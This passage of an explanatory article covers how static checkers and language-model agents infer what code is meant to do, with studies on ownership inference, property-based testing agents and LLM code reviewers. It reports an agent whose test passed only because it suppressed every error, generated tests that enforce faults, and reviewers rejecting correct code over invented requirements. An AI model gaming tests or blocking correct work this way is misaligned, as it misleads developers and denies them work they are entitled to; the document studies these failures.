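With accurate names, the first row contributes 0.1512 × 0.64 = 0.0968 out of a total of 0.1150, or about 0.84. With misleading names, it contributes 0.1512 × 0.04 = 0.0060 out of 0.0754, or about 0.08, even though the code behaves identically.

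In the second case, the checker would most likely choose the specification in which `fopen` returns nothing that needs releasing. It would then pass code that forgets to call `fclose`, even though a program that leaves too many files open can become unable to open more. It would also pass code that reads from the file after closing it, because under this specification `fclose` is a harmless use of the pointer.

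### Why names matter most for rarely used functions

Large programs offer more than three lines of evidence, but most of their functions have few callers. In all five codebases that Kremenek and colleagues studied, the median function was called from only two places that the checker could use. Between 20% and 33% of functions had five or more such places.

More call sites don't necessarily correct a misleading name. With the simple behaviour factor, the code has no bugs under either of the leading specifications, so each gets 0.9 at every call site, and a thousand call sites would leave the odds between them unchanged. Kremenek's full version grades behaviour more finely. It gives 1.0 when a function claims the resource at the very end, 0.5 when nothing is owned, 0.3 when the resource is used again after being claimed, 0.1 for a leak and 0.01 for any other error. Each ordinary use of a file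 then favours the correct specification over its main rival by two to one.

The next table uses these illustrative weights to give the probability of the correct specification when every call site repeats the same three-line pattern.

| Call sites | No keywords | Accurate names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

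The names have a fixed weight, while the behavioural evidence grows with every call site. With two call sites, whether the checker gets the specification right depends on the names, but with ten the names hardly matter. Real call sites vary more than these and some contain bugs, so the evidence would build up more slowly.

### How well it worked

Kremenek and colleagues tested the method on the graphics library SDL, the remote-login program OpenSSH, the image editor GIMP, and two operating-system kernels, Linux and Apple's XNU. They classified around 1,000 functions by hand for comparison. They chose these from a list of functions rather than a list of calls to give rarely used functions an equal chance of selection, which made the test harder.

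The method got 80–90% of the answers right on the first three codebases and XNU. It started with no known answers, not even for the standard memory functions. It did worse on Linux, where it could find 70% of the functions that return ownership only by mislabelling 30% of those that don't. Overall accuracy, including Linux, was 90% for functions with at least five call sites.

The team also measured how much extra information helped the method on XNU. They gave it ten keywords and 100 functions with known answers, then tested it on another 100.

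| Evidence | Accuracy on XNU |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and prior beliefs | 81.2% |
| The same, with known answers | 84.2% |
| The same, with keywords | 89.1% |
| The same, with keywords and known answers | 90.1% |

Keywords helped more than known answers did, although the method also needed the known functions to learn how much weight to give each keyword. The last increase, from 89.1% to 90.1%, is about one more correct answer in a test of this size, so it could easily be chance.

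When the team removed the behavioural evidence but kept the keywords and prior beliefs, the method was 22–33% worse at recognising the functions that return or claim ownership. Its most confident answers were still usually right, but accuracy dropped quickly as confidence fell.

The way callers use a function can also reveal things that are hard to see in its code. GIMP calls a library function, `gtk_container_get_children`, that returns a newly created list, and one piece of GIMP code lost its reference to the list without releasing it. Without analysing the library, the method inferred from GIMP's use of the function that the caller owned the list, which exposed the leak. Ownership would have been much harder to infer from the library's code, which copies the list element by element and then reverses it.

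On SDL, the method also found more than 40 functions that allocate or release resources and that a commercial checker, Coverity Prevent, had missed. Many belonged to outside libraries that nobody had described to Prevent. Prevent found four that the method had missed.

### Reusing confirmed answers

Kremenek and colleagues suggest running the inference every night along with a team's other checks. When programmers investigate the resulting bug reports, they confirm or correct some of the inferred answers, and the next run treats these as known. The team can therefore build up a specification as it works instead of writing one in advance.

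Each confirmed answer also helps with other functions. If someone confirms that `fclose` claims ownership, only the four rows of the table with "yes" for `fclose` remain, and their products add up to 0.164. The probability of the correct specification rises from 0.483 to 0.151/0.164 = 0.92. With the misleading names, it would rise from 0.08 to 0.83. The confirmation also helps with other functions that open files if the program later passes their results to `fclose`. A mistaken confirmation would affect other functions just as easily, so it is worth recording who confirmed an answer and on what grounds.

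### Code that does not fit the model

Some functions fit neither of the ownership roles the checker can assign. For example, a function may share a resource among several owners and keep a count of them. Whichever role the checker gives such a function, it will report spurious errors throughout the program, and these will distort its conclusions about other functions.

Kremenek and colleagues deal with this by adding a "does not fit" label. Call sites that involve a function with this label get a factor of about 0.2, which is a little higher than the factor for an error but lower than the one for acceptable behaviour. A strong prior also counts against the label, so the method uses it only when every other label produces many errors. It then stops using those call sites as evidence.

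In Linux, this picked out a function called `IS_ERR_PTR`. Linux programmers sometimes store an error code in a pointer instead of a memory address, and use this function to test for it. If the test succeeds, there is nothing to release, but the checker treated the pointer as a resource the program had failed to release. The pattern occurred hundreds of times, and the method gave a probability of 0.99 that the function did not fit. The researchers investigated and changed the checker to account for the practice, which made those call sites useful evidence again.

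Engler's team had run into the same practice five years earlier. One caller of a function named `seg_alloc` tested its result for an error code, while another tested for null. The null test could never detect a failure, so when one occurred, the program would write to an invalid address and corrupt memory. The researchers hadn't known that such an error was possible, and found it only because the two callers' tests differed.

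If most programmers misuse a function, every plausible role for it will produce errors, just as if the function lay outside the model. The checker would then label the function "does not fit", discard the evidence and pass the misuse. A person should therefore review functions with high "does not fit" scores, as happened in the Linux case.

### Is most code correct?

Both methods assume that programmers usually get things right. Engler and colleagues state this assumption and add that if it were false, there would be worse problems than a few bugs. In Kremenek's method, the 0.9 for code without bugs represents the assumption. But if 999 of 1,000 uses are wrong in the same way, the wrong usage scores 10.4 as a candidate rule, and the one correct use goes to the top of the list of errors.

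Cryptography in Android apps is the standard counterexample to inferring correct usage from common usage. *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues) found at least one mistake in 88% of the apps it checked that use cryptographic functions (10,327 of 11,748). *Negative Results on Mining Crypto-API Usage Rules in Android Apps* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2019) concluded that counting common usage is unsuitable for finding the rules of cryptography in these apps because so much of that usage is wrong.

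The 88% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts apps while the ranking methods count uses. If every app made ten cryptographic calls and each had an independent 19% chance of being wrong, 88% of apps would contain a mistake even though 81% of calls were correct. Some of the mistakes may also be harmless. In *To Fix or Not to Fix*, Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) cite studies that put the share of affected apps at 87% to 96%, but point out that those studies did not examine how valid or severe the findings were. The checker that Gao and colleagues used flags the old hash function MD5 even when an app uses it only to name cached files. The majority seems to be an unreliable guide in this area, but the evidence does not show that most calls are wrong.

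One alternative is to learn from what programmers change, assuming that they tend to replace wrong code with right code. Paletov, Tsankov and Raychev (2018), in *Inferring crypto API rules from code changes*, filtered out more than 99% of changes as irrelevant. Over 80% of what remained were security fixes, from which they identified 13 rules. Gao and colleagues tried a similar idea on 598,875 releases of 39,213 Android apps, but found that updates did not tend to correct misuse, and that when one did, later updates soon reintroduced the same mistake. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues examined updates in general, while Paletov and colleagues kept only a small, carefully selected fraction of changes. If so, changes are useful evidence only after someone has separated the deliberate repairs from the rest.

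The most common usage can suggest the wrong rule even when most programmers are competent. The z statistic treats every use as an independent choice, but programmers copy code. Engler and colleagues found one locking error that someone had pasted into five device drivers, and another mistake in seven places. A single prolific programmer can distort the count in the same way. Engler and colleagues also describe a function in a commercial system that could once fail but later could not. Four callers still checked it for failure because programmers had taken the old checks as the right way to call it.

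Rare usage may also be correct. A Java programmer who needs to ensure that a list isn't empty can call `isEmpty`, check its size or add an element first, and a tool that learns only the most common way may flag the others. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors*, Amann, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) tested four tools that mine common usage from Java projects and report departures from it. On real projects, the tools missed most of the known misuses, and most of their reports were wrong. Amann and colleagues mainly blame the "naive assumption" that a departure from the most frequent usage is a misuse, and recommend models that estimate how likely a usage is in its context.

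Earlier research found that a single project often contains too few examples to learn from, and evidence from a later detector, MUDetect, supports this. *Investigating next steps in static API misuse detection* (2019) reports that MUDetect found twice as many misuses as earlier detectors, with 2.5 times their precision (the share of reports that are right). When it learned from many projects instead of only the one it was checking, both figures rose to almost four times those of the earlier detectors. Learning from other projects works for widely used libraries, but it can't show how a team meant its own internal functions to work.

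Code can be consistent and still be wrong. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, describe a function that cancels a payment after checking that it belongs to the right website, but not that it belongs to the user who is cancelling it. The function doesn't contradict itself, and if the rest of the project omitted the same check, the omission wouldn't look unusual either. Of 50 recent security flaws they examined, 21 depended on facts that no general pattern can express, such as who has permission to do what. To find these flaws, a checker has to judge whether the programmer's assumptions were reasonable, and Liu and Böhme use a language model to do this.

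## Inferring the specification with a language model

A language model can read names, docstrings and calling code together, without the keyword lists and rule templates that earlier tools needed. It can also draw on general knowledge, for example that a probability never exceeds 1. Several recent tools turn the model's guess about what a function should do into *property-based tests*, which a machine can run.

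An ordinary test gives one input and the expected output, for example that sorting [1, 3, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. A property-based test gives a rule for all inputs, such as "no element of the sorted list is smaller than the one before it", and a testing framework generates inputs to look for a counterexample. Nobody has to work out the right output for each input, which avoids part of the oracle problem. The rule still has to be correct and strong enough to catch errors. This one is too weak on its own, because a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

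The Python testing framework Hypothesis has long included a "ghostwriter" that drafts property-based tests using fixed rules of thumb. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an AI agent that infers the properties and drafts the tests.

### From signals to a bug report

The agent is a set of written instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It first works out whether its target is a function, a file or a module. It then reads the signatures, docstrings and source code, along with related files and the code that calls the target.

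The agent proposes properties based on this material. Its instructions list patterns that often work. For example, decoding an encoded value should give back the original, and a fast version of an algorithm should agree with a slow one. Some properties, such as sin(π − x) = sin(x), can be checked even when nobody knows the right output. The instructions allow the agent to test only properties that the docstring, comments or calling code support, not ones it merely thinks are true.

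Next, the agent writes the tests and chooses which inputs to generate. It looks at the callers again, because a failure on a negative number matters little if every caller rejects negative numbers first. Where the limits are unclear, the agent is instructed to leave out some valid inputs rather than include invalid ones.

The agent then runs the tests. When one fails, it has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. It considers whether the failure is repeatable, whether the input is realistic, whether the code is claimed to have the property, and whether the problem would affect real users. If the failure looks like a false alarm, the agent revises the test and runs it again.

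The agent also rechecks tests that pass. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later account of the project, describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed every error. When the agent removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug.

If the agent concludes that a bug is real, it writes a report with the failing input, a short script that reproduces the problem, an explanation and sometimes a proposed fix.

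Deciding what to do about failing tests carries the most risk. By then the agent has learned more about how the code behaves, but hardly anything more about what its authors wanted. It may keep a test based on a wrong guess, or change a correct test to match faulty code.

### A run on 100 Python packages

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent on 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages, using Claude Opus 4.1. They chose 30 of the packages by hand and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent wrote 984 bug reports, with at least one for 84% of the modules, at about $5.56 per report.

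The team could not check all 984 reports, so they had Claude score each one and drew 50 at random from the top 80%. Two researchers judged each sampled report independently and then discussed their disagreements. They concluded that 56% described valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and that 32% were also worth reporting to the package's maintainers. If a checker blocked code based on such reports, the other 44% would be false blocks.

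These figures are less reliable than they appear. Before the discussion, the two reviewers' agreement had a kappa of only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed about whether the code was wrong, even with the code, the failing input and a written argument in front of them. The sample also left out the lowest-scoring fifth of the reports, so the rate for all 984 is probably lower than 56%.

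Ranking the reports helped a good deal. The researchers used what they had learned to write a better scoring guide, and Claude applied it to every report. Of the 21 reports with full marks, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. With so few reports, the true share of valid reports at that score could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 95%. A team with limited time would do best to start at the top of the list, as Engler's team did with its ranked violations.

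For a later run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers paid three experts to review the most serious reports, at an average of an hour per bug. They discarded a report if any expert doubted it was valid. Most teams couldn't put nearly that much effort into a code change, though a better model might reduce the effort needed.

### One correct inference and two wrong ones

Amazon's `aws-lambda-powertools` package had a function for splitting a dictionary, Python's structure for storing values under keys, into smaller ones. Slightly shortened, it read:

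```python
def slice_dictionary(data, chunk_size):
    for _ in range(0, len(data), chunk_size):
        yield {key: data[key] for key in islice(data, chunk_size)}
```

From this the agent inferred that the chunks, put back together, should give the original dictionary. Its test, also shortened, was:

```python
def test_chunks_recombine(data, chunk_size):
    rebuilt = {}
    for chunk in slice_dictionary(data, chunk_size):
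        rebuilt.update(chunk)
    assert rebuilt == data
```

The test failed on a dictionary with two entries and a chunk size of 1. Each pass through the loop reads from the beginning again, so the function returns the first chunk repeatedly and loses the rest of the data. The maintainers acknowledged the bug and merged a fix. The inference was safe because the name, the `chunk_size` parameter and the loop all suggested the same intended behavior, and hardly anyone would want the first chunk repeated.

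The agent had similar evidence for `LookupDict`, a class in the web library `requests`. The class inherits from Python's built-in `dict`, so the agent tested whether it behaves like a dictionary and found that it doesn't. A user had raised the same complaint on GitHub in 2022, and a maintainer had replied that the class was never meant to work like a dictionary. Both the name and the base class misled the agent. It had internet access, so it could have found the maintainer's reply by searching the project's past issues.

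The third case concerns `easter`, a `python-dateutil` function that returns the date of Easter. The agent assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday in March or April. For the year 2480, the function's Julian option returned 19 April, which Python's calendar treats as a Friday, and its Orthodox option returned 5 May. The agent reported both as errors.

Both dates are correct. The Julian option gives the date in the old Julian calendar, which will be 16 days behind the modern one in 2480, so 19 April and 5 May are the same day, a Sunday. Python showed a Friday because it treated the Julian date as a modern one. Orthodox Easter can also fall in May on the modern calendar, as it did in 2024. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended but agreed it was confusing. The agent's suggested fix would have broken correct code by making the function raise an error for any date that wasn't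 a Sunday in March or April.

Easter does fall on a Sunday, but the agent applied that rule to a date without checking which calendar the date was in. A checker might make a similar mistake by applying calendar months to `month_fraction`. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code makes an implicit assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is right.

A correct specification doesn't guarantee a correct repair. The agent's specification correctly required samples from the Wald distribution to be positive, and the agent found that the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative ones. Its proposed fix replaced the negative values with zero. The researchers traced the fault to a loss of precision in the calculation and wrote a different fix, which NumPy's maintainers merged.

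### When a checker adopts the code's mistakes

The agent's rule of testing only properties claimed in the code reduces false alarms. But the code is then judged by a standard taken from the code itself, which Howden's external oracle was meant to avoid. A test derived only from the code of `month_fraction` would pass even if the landlord wanted something else, just as a prover could still certify the function.

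*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers took 145 pull requests from three large Python projects and inserted small faults, such as a changed comparison or constant. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code without seeing the correct version, and the researchers ran each test on both versions.

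Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they enforced the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and revealed it. The remaining tests gave the same result on both versions. In one case from the scientific library SciPy, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, which made an ordinary call fail, and the generated test required that call to raise an error.

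Such a test contributes to a false pass when the team merges the faulty code, and to a false block when someone later repairs it. Charoosaei and colleagues followed the tests through later changes to the projects and found that 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed with their fault present at the end of the period studied.

Part of the imbalance comes from the procedure. The model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the given code, as many test generators require, and this removes tests that would have revealed the fault. The researchers included tests that still failed after the last turn, and only those could reveal a fault. A tool builder can avoid losing these tests by reporting a failing test as a possible bug instead of repairing or discarding it. The faults were also artificial, and the model was small.

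An older experiment found an effect even without such a revision step. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, asked 11 language models to write tests for short programming exercises. On one benchmark, models given a task description and correct code wrote tests that caught 87.4% of known bugs, compared with 75.0% when the code was incorrect. For 41 examples from real projects, where the models saw only code, the rate fell from 13.5% with correct code to 7.1% with incorrect code. These models are now old, so the effect may differ in size for newer ones. The benchmark result is more useful because it shows that faulty code can mislead a model that has also read the task description.

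### Recognising a bug and specifying it anyway

In *Seeking Specifications*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write formal specifications for 50 C programs. They used correct and buggy versions of the programs and replaced the function names in some. The model failed to identify a program's purpose in only three of nearly 600 attempts. When the function names were the original ones, it noticed the inserted bug in 110 of 150 attempts, although nobody had told it to look for one.

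Even when the model noticed a bug, it usually specified the code as written. One program was meant to test whether a word reads the same backwards, but began its comparison one place past the last letter. The model pointed out the mistake in its reasoning, but decided that its task was to describe the given code and wrote a specification that matched the bug. When the researchers told the model that the code might be wrong and asked for the intended behaviour, the specifications came closer to what the programmer had meant.

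This is consistent with the other results, because a model can correctly infer what a program is for and still write tests that accept its faults, particularly if the tests have to pass. Anyone who builds a checker should therefore include a sentence telling the model that the code may be wrong.

The study's programs also favoured the model. Many were textbook exercises such as binary search, whose purpose a model can recognise from its training. In the three failures, the bug had made the program resemble a different, sensible program. `month_fraction` has this problem from the start because it has two readings. A company's refund policy would be harder still to infer, since no textbook contains it.

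### Starting from the request

If the code doesn't reliably show what it was meant to do, a checker can start from the request instead. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 25 web applications that AI agents had built from product requirements documents, which describe in some detail what each application should do.

Their request-first agent must read the requirements and list properties in plain English before it opens the code. It then uses the code to find inputs and sequences of actions that might break those properties, and it can add new properties. It must not treat the code as evidence of what is correct. The code-first agent, adapted from Maaz's, sees the code but not the requirements. Both agents use Claude Opus 5.

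Together the agents found 169 candidate bugs. They found 70 with both methods, 56 with only the request-first method, and 43 with only the code-first method.

The two agents differed more in the kinds of bug they found than in the totals. Of the 56 bugs that only the request-first agent found, 34 involved logic errors, such as wrong calculations, or records in the wrong state, compared with 13 of the 43 that only the code-first agent found. Badly handled input accounted for 21 of the code-first agent's 43 and 9 of the request-first agent's 56.

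One application imitated Instagram and was required to let users follow public accounts immediately. The request-first agent tested this for pairs of accounts with six different histories, and the application failed for one of them. If Ann asked to follow Ben while his account was private, and Ben then made it public, trying again still left Ann's request pending, and Ben's posts never reached her feed. The code returned the status of the existing request, so nothing in it looked inconsistent.

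In an application modelled on GitHub, two people could save changes to the same branch at the same moment, receive confirmation, and find that one set of changes had vanished. The code-first agent had also tested simultaneous actions, but only where the code documented a guarantee about them. The function that saved changes had no docstring and no lock, so the agent found no guarantee to test. The request-first agent had one to test because the requirements treated a branch's history as append-only.

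The code-first agent found problems that a requirements document probably wouldn't mention. In an online shop, only some pages checked that a quantity was a valid number, so a malformed quantity caused a server error and an empty one added a single item to the basket. An events site checked each new username as typed, but converted some characters to a standard form before storing it. Someone whose username contained those characters could register and then be unable to log in.

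The source of the specification can matter even when both methods find the bug. In a chat application modelled on Discord, a member with the right permission could remove others, except those of higher rank. The server enforced this rule, and the application checked it separately to decide whether to show the "remove" button. For two members of equal rank, the server allowed the removal but the application hid the button. The code-first agent detected the disagreement, as Engler's tool could detect contradictory beliefs, but could not determine which side was right. It proposed changing the server's rule, which was already correct. The request-first agent had the requirements, which allowed removal at equal rank, and proposed changing the button.

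### How much the request contributes

The request-first agent found 126 bugs and the code-first agent 113, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12), so the comparison doesn't show that starting from the request finds more bugs overall. When Shukla and colleagues ran each method three times and reviewed all the results together, the request-first agent found 131, 115 and 123 candidates and the code-first agent 118, 130 and 131. The agents still differed in the kinds of bugs they found, with input handling making up 26–27% of the request-first agent's bugs and 42–48% of the code-first agent's.

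Chance also explains some of the low overlap, since even a second run of the same method would find some new bugs. The six runs together produced 270 distinct candidates, far more than any single run.

Claude Opus 5 also decided which failing tests revealed real bugs and which shared a cause. It wasn't told which method had produced each test, but it may make the same mistakes as the agents. Two of the researchers checked 25 of the candidate bugs and judged them all real, though four were of uncertain importance.

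The two agents' instructions also differed in ways unrelated to the source of the properties. An earlier comparison by the same researchers is a better test of the source's effect because its instructions were closely matched. In that comparison, one agent took its properties only from the requirements and the other only from the code, and neither could change what its properties meant afterwards. The table gives the bugs found in both comparisons and in a further test on known bugs.

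| Comparison | Request or documentation first | Code first | Found by both | Only the former | Only the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and then code, against code alone | 126 | 113 | 70 | 56 | 43 |
| Properties from requirements only, against properties from code only | 78 | 117 | 37 | 41 | 80 |
| 365 bugs inserted into Python libraries | 321 (88%) | 309 (85%) | 288 | 33 | 21 |

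With matched instructions, the agent that relied on the requirements alone found a third fewer bugs than the code-based agent, even though it wrote 704 tests to the other's 502. It still found 41 bugs that the code-based agent missed. The requirements are therefore a valuable starting point but work poorly alone, because a checker also needs the code to see where the intended behavior might fail. Because of these results, the researchers let the request-first agent in the main comparison add properties after reading the code.

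The third row is little help in choosing between code and request, because both agents received the library's documentation as well as its code. Such documentation describes functions one by one, in much the same terms as the code does, and the two agents found mostly the same bugs. Shukla and colleagues had to regenerate the documentation for this test because the benchmark's own version sometimes revealed the inserted bugs.

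### What the request leaves out

Few teams write requirements as thorough as those in Shukla's study. More often, a checker gets a ticket of a sentence or two. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much the missing details matter. They wrote short tickets for small Python functions and, for each one, about five rules that supply the details. For example, the ticket for `clamp` asks for a function that limits a number to a range, and one of its rules requires an error if the lower limit is above the upper one.

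Claude models wrote the functions from the tickets alone. Without seeing the code, another Claude model then wrote tests, either from the ticket and the rules or from the ticket and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and unusual cases. It wrote the same number of tests in both conditions. A function counted as faulty if it failed a separate set of hidden tests.

On the eight main tasks, 30 of the 48 functions had bugs. Tests based on the rules caught all 30, and tests based on the ticket and the instruction caught 18. Tests based on the ticket alone caught none, and twice as many of them caught only three. The tests caught 27 when the researchers gave the rules as a plain paragraph, but only two when they left out the rules and asked the model to plan its tests carefully.

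After the models had repaired their functions using the failing tests, the rules led to correct code 38 percentage points more often than the ticket and the instruction did, for each of three Claude models. On three trickier tasks, the rule-based tests never failed correct code, while the ticket-based tests did so in 33% of checks because the model had invented requirements.

These effects are large, but the experiment was designed to bring them out. The researchers wrote the tickets, the rules and most of the hidden tests, and the typical bug was a missing input check mentioned in a rule but not in the ticket. A tester who knew the rule had information that nobody could reliably infer from the ticket. On eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, the models made no mistakes, so the rules couldn't improve the results. The functions were also small. But the result held on existing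 library code that the researchers hadn't written, where rule-based tests caught 90% of the bugs and ticket-based tests caught 40%.

Haeri and Ghelichi withheld the code from the tester because they assumed that a model that reads a bug tends to take it as intended. Their experiment therefore doesn't measure how far faulty code misleads a tester.

In one of the smaller tests, a model derived the rules from the ticket by itself and recovered only part of the benefit, because it restated the normal case and missed the unusual ones. In another, the researchers deleted the rules about invalid input, and detection on the main tasks fell from 30 bugs to 6. A checker that infers rules from a brief request is likely to overlook the same cases as the model that wrote the code. Someone who knows the subject can add the missing rules, often in only a few lines.

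*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), a pilot study of ten real bugs in a Java library, offers some support for working from the request alone. Five language models wrote expected results from a business requirement without seeing the code, and these agreed more closely with the requirement than with the code. But the researchers wrote each requirement from the known fix, so it described the behaviour that the code got wrong, which an ordinary request might not mention.

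### Existing tests as another source

Projects with no usable request often have tests that people wrote earlier, and these record some of what the developers wanted. But each test covers only one case. If a test adds the number 1 to an empty list and then checks that the list's length is 1, a tool has to work out that the expected length counts the items and doesn't depend on which number was added.

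In *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the test, including its names and comments, and writes a checker that monitors the running program. For the list, the checker keeps its own count, updates it with each addition or removal, and compares it with the length the program reports. The tool produced 334 checkers from 400 tests in four large Java systems. Souza and colleagues counted 300 as correct because they raised no false alarms on other tests from the same project.

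That standard can show that a checker agrees with the project's other tests, but those tests may be wrong. If a team has accepted generated tests like those in Charoosaei's study, such a tool could turn a test that enforces a fault into a rule for the whole program. It is therefore worth recording whether a person or a model wrote each test, and whether its expected values came from the request or the code.

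## How a wrong inference blocks correct work

A checker with the wrong idea of what code is for can reject code that does its job. For example, `month_fraction` in a bond-pricing project correctly divides by 30. The checker might add a requirement nobody set, such as an error for a negative number of days. It might apply the general convention that months have their calendar lengths, though the code departs from it on purpose. It might assume that `days can arrive as text from a web form, and object that dividing text by a number crashes. Or it might run a test that calls the function `fraction_of_month`, a name the task never mentioned. The agent that expected `LookupDict` to act like a dictionary and `easter` to return a Sunday on the modern calendar also applied general conventions to exceptions.

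### Rejecting correct code with the requirement in hand

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured how often language models reject correct programs. They used more than 700 short Python tasks from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired each written requirement with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged the programs without running them. Jin and Chen asked for only a yes or no in one prompt and for an explanation as well in another. In the longest prompt, they asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

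The table gives the results on HumanEval, with false blocks before the slash and false passes after it.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
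| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

When asked only for a verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26.2% of the correct programs and accepted 2.44% of the buggy ones. On MBPP, it rejected 58.5% of the correct programs. Asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix raised the number of correct HumanEval programs it rejected from 43 to 120, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to none. On all three benchmarks, all five models rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, although asking for an explanation alone sometimes reduced these rejections.

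The longest prompt may suggest to the model that something is wrong, since two of its three steps apply only if the answer is no. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 answers, and in 93% of these it rejected a program and then explained why the program was correct.

Some of the rejections may be defensible. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a benchmark's solution may reflect only one of several valid readings of the requirement. All five models are also old by late-2026 standards, so the rates are weak evidence of what a current model would do. But these models were given the requirement and still rejected programs for breaking rules it didn't contain, and a checker that has to infer the requirement has even more room to make this mistake.

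### What the models objected to

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason that the model gave.

| Main objection | Share |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the task did not contain | 14.1% |
| A boundary is wrong, for example `<` instead of `≤` | 13.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the model had misread | 11.7% |
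| Anything else, including assumed input types, imagined crashes, and complaints about speed or style | 12.8% |

When models rejected an algorithm as wrong, they often gave no input on which it would fail. Each rejection went into only one category, so some of these vague rejections could also stem from an invented requirement, and the 14.1% figure for invented requirements may be too low. Assumed input types and complaints about style were small problems by comparison.

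The researchers suggest making the model cite the clause that the code violates and give a concrete input on which the code goes wrong. A checker that infers its specification has no clause to cite, but it could cite the docstring or calling code that supports its inference, as Maaz's agent had to do.

The study can't show how often a model misapplies a convention to code that deliberately departs from it, because the benchmark functions stand alone, outside any project that could have unusual conventions.

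### Why most blocks can be wrong

A false-block rate of 26% sounds tolerable if the reviewer also catches nearly every bug. Whether it is tolerable depends on the base rate, the share of submissions that are faulty before any check. Suppose that a team receives 1,000 submissions, of which 50 are faulty, and that its reviewer has the HumanEval rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5:

correct submissions blocked = 950 × 0.262 ≈ 249

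faulty submissions blocked = 50 × (1 − 0.0244) ≈ 49

share of blocks that are wrong = 249 / (249 + 49) ≈ 84%

The reviewer lets through only about one faulty submission, which cuts the share of faulty code from 5% of what comes in to about 0.2% of what it accepts. Its approval is therefore good evidence that code is correct. But five out of six blocks are mistakes, so a block is poor evidence that code is faulty.

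In general, if *b* is the base rate, *f* the false-block rate and *m* the false-pass rate, then

share of blocks that are wrong = (1 − b)f / ((1 − b)f + b(1 − m))

Half of the programs in the benchmark were buggy, and at that base rate only 21% of the reviewer's blocks would be wrong. For the same reviewer, that share is four times as high in a project where most code is correct. Catching more bugs would hardly help, since a reviewer that caught all 50 would still be wrong in 83% of its blocks. To be right in half of them, it would have to cut its false-block rate to about 5%.

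### Newer models

By late 2026 some models were well below 5%, at least on small pieces of code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each pair had a correct module and a faulty one for the same specification, and most of the faults were real mistakes by language models. The reviewing models read the specification and one module, and could not run anything.

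Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct modules, Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.3%, GPT-5.4 28.9% and GPT-4.1 58.8%. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, so they differed mainly in how much correct work they rejected. Together, the 12 models rejected correct modules 325 times and passed faulty ones 59 times.

Mahmud found that some rejections of correct code came from invented requirements, for example about timing, how a circuit resets, or coding conventions. Others came from objections to legal syntax or from misapplied language rules. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash made a wrong assumption about the type of a value and rejected a correct multiplier with 98% confidence. It believed that shifting a four-bit number would cut off the upper bits, but Verilog extends the number to eight bits there because the result goes into an eight-bit wire.

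All 12 reviewers rejected one "correct" module, and they had a point. The benchmark's reference solution did not match one entry in the specification's table of required outputs.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI code review under conditions closer to those of a real project. They gave three Claude 5.5 models the repository of Django, a Python web framework, along with a reported issue, an AI-written patch and the ability to run code. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that pairs real GitHub issues with tests. All 90 patches had passed those tests, but the researchers' final labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

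Unlike those in Jin and Chen's study, these reviewers accepted wrong patches more often than they rejected correct ones. Depending on the model and its effort setting, they rejected 6% to 20% of the correct patches and accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong ones. The low rate of false rejections is partly due to the prompt, which limited rejection to patches with an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

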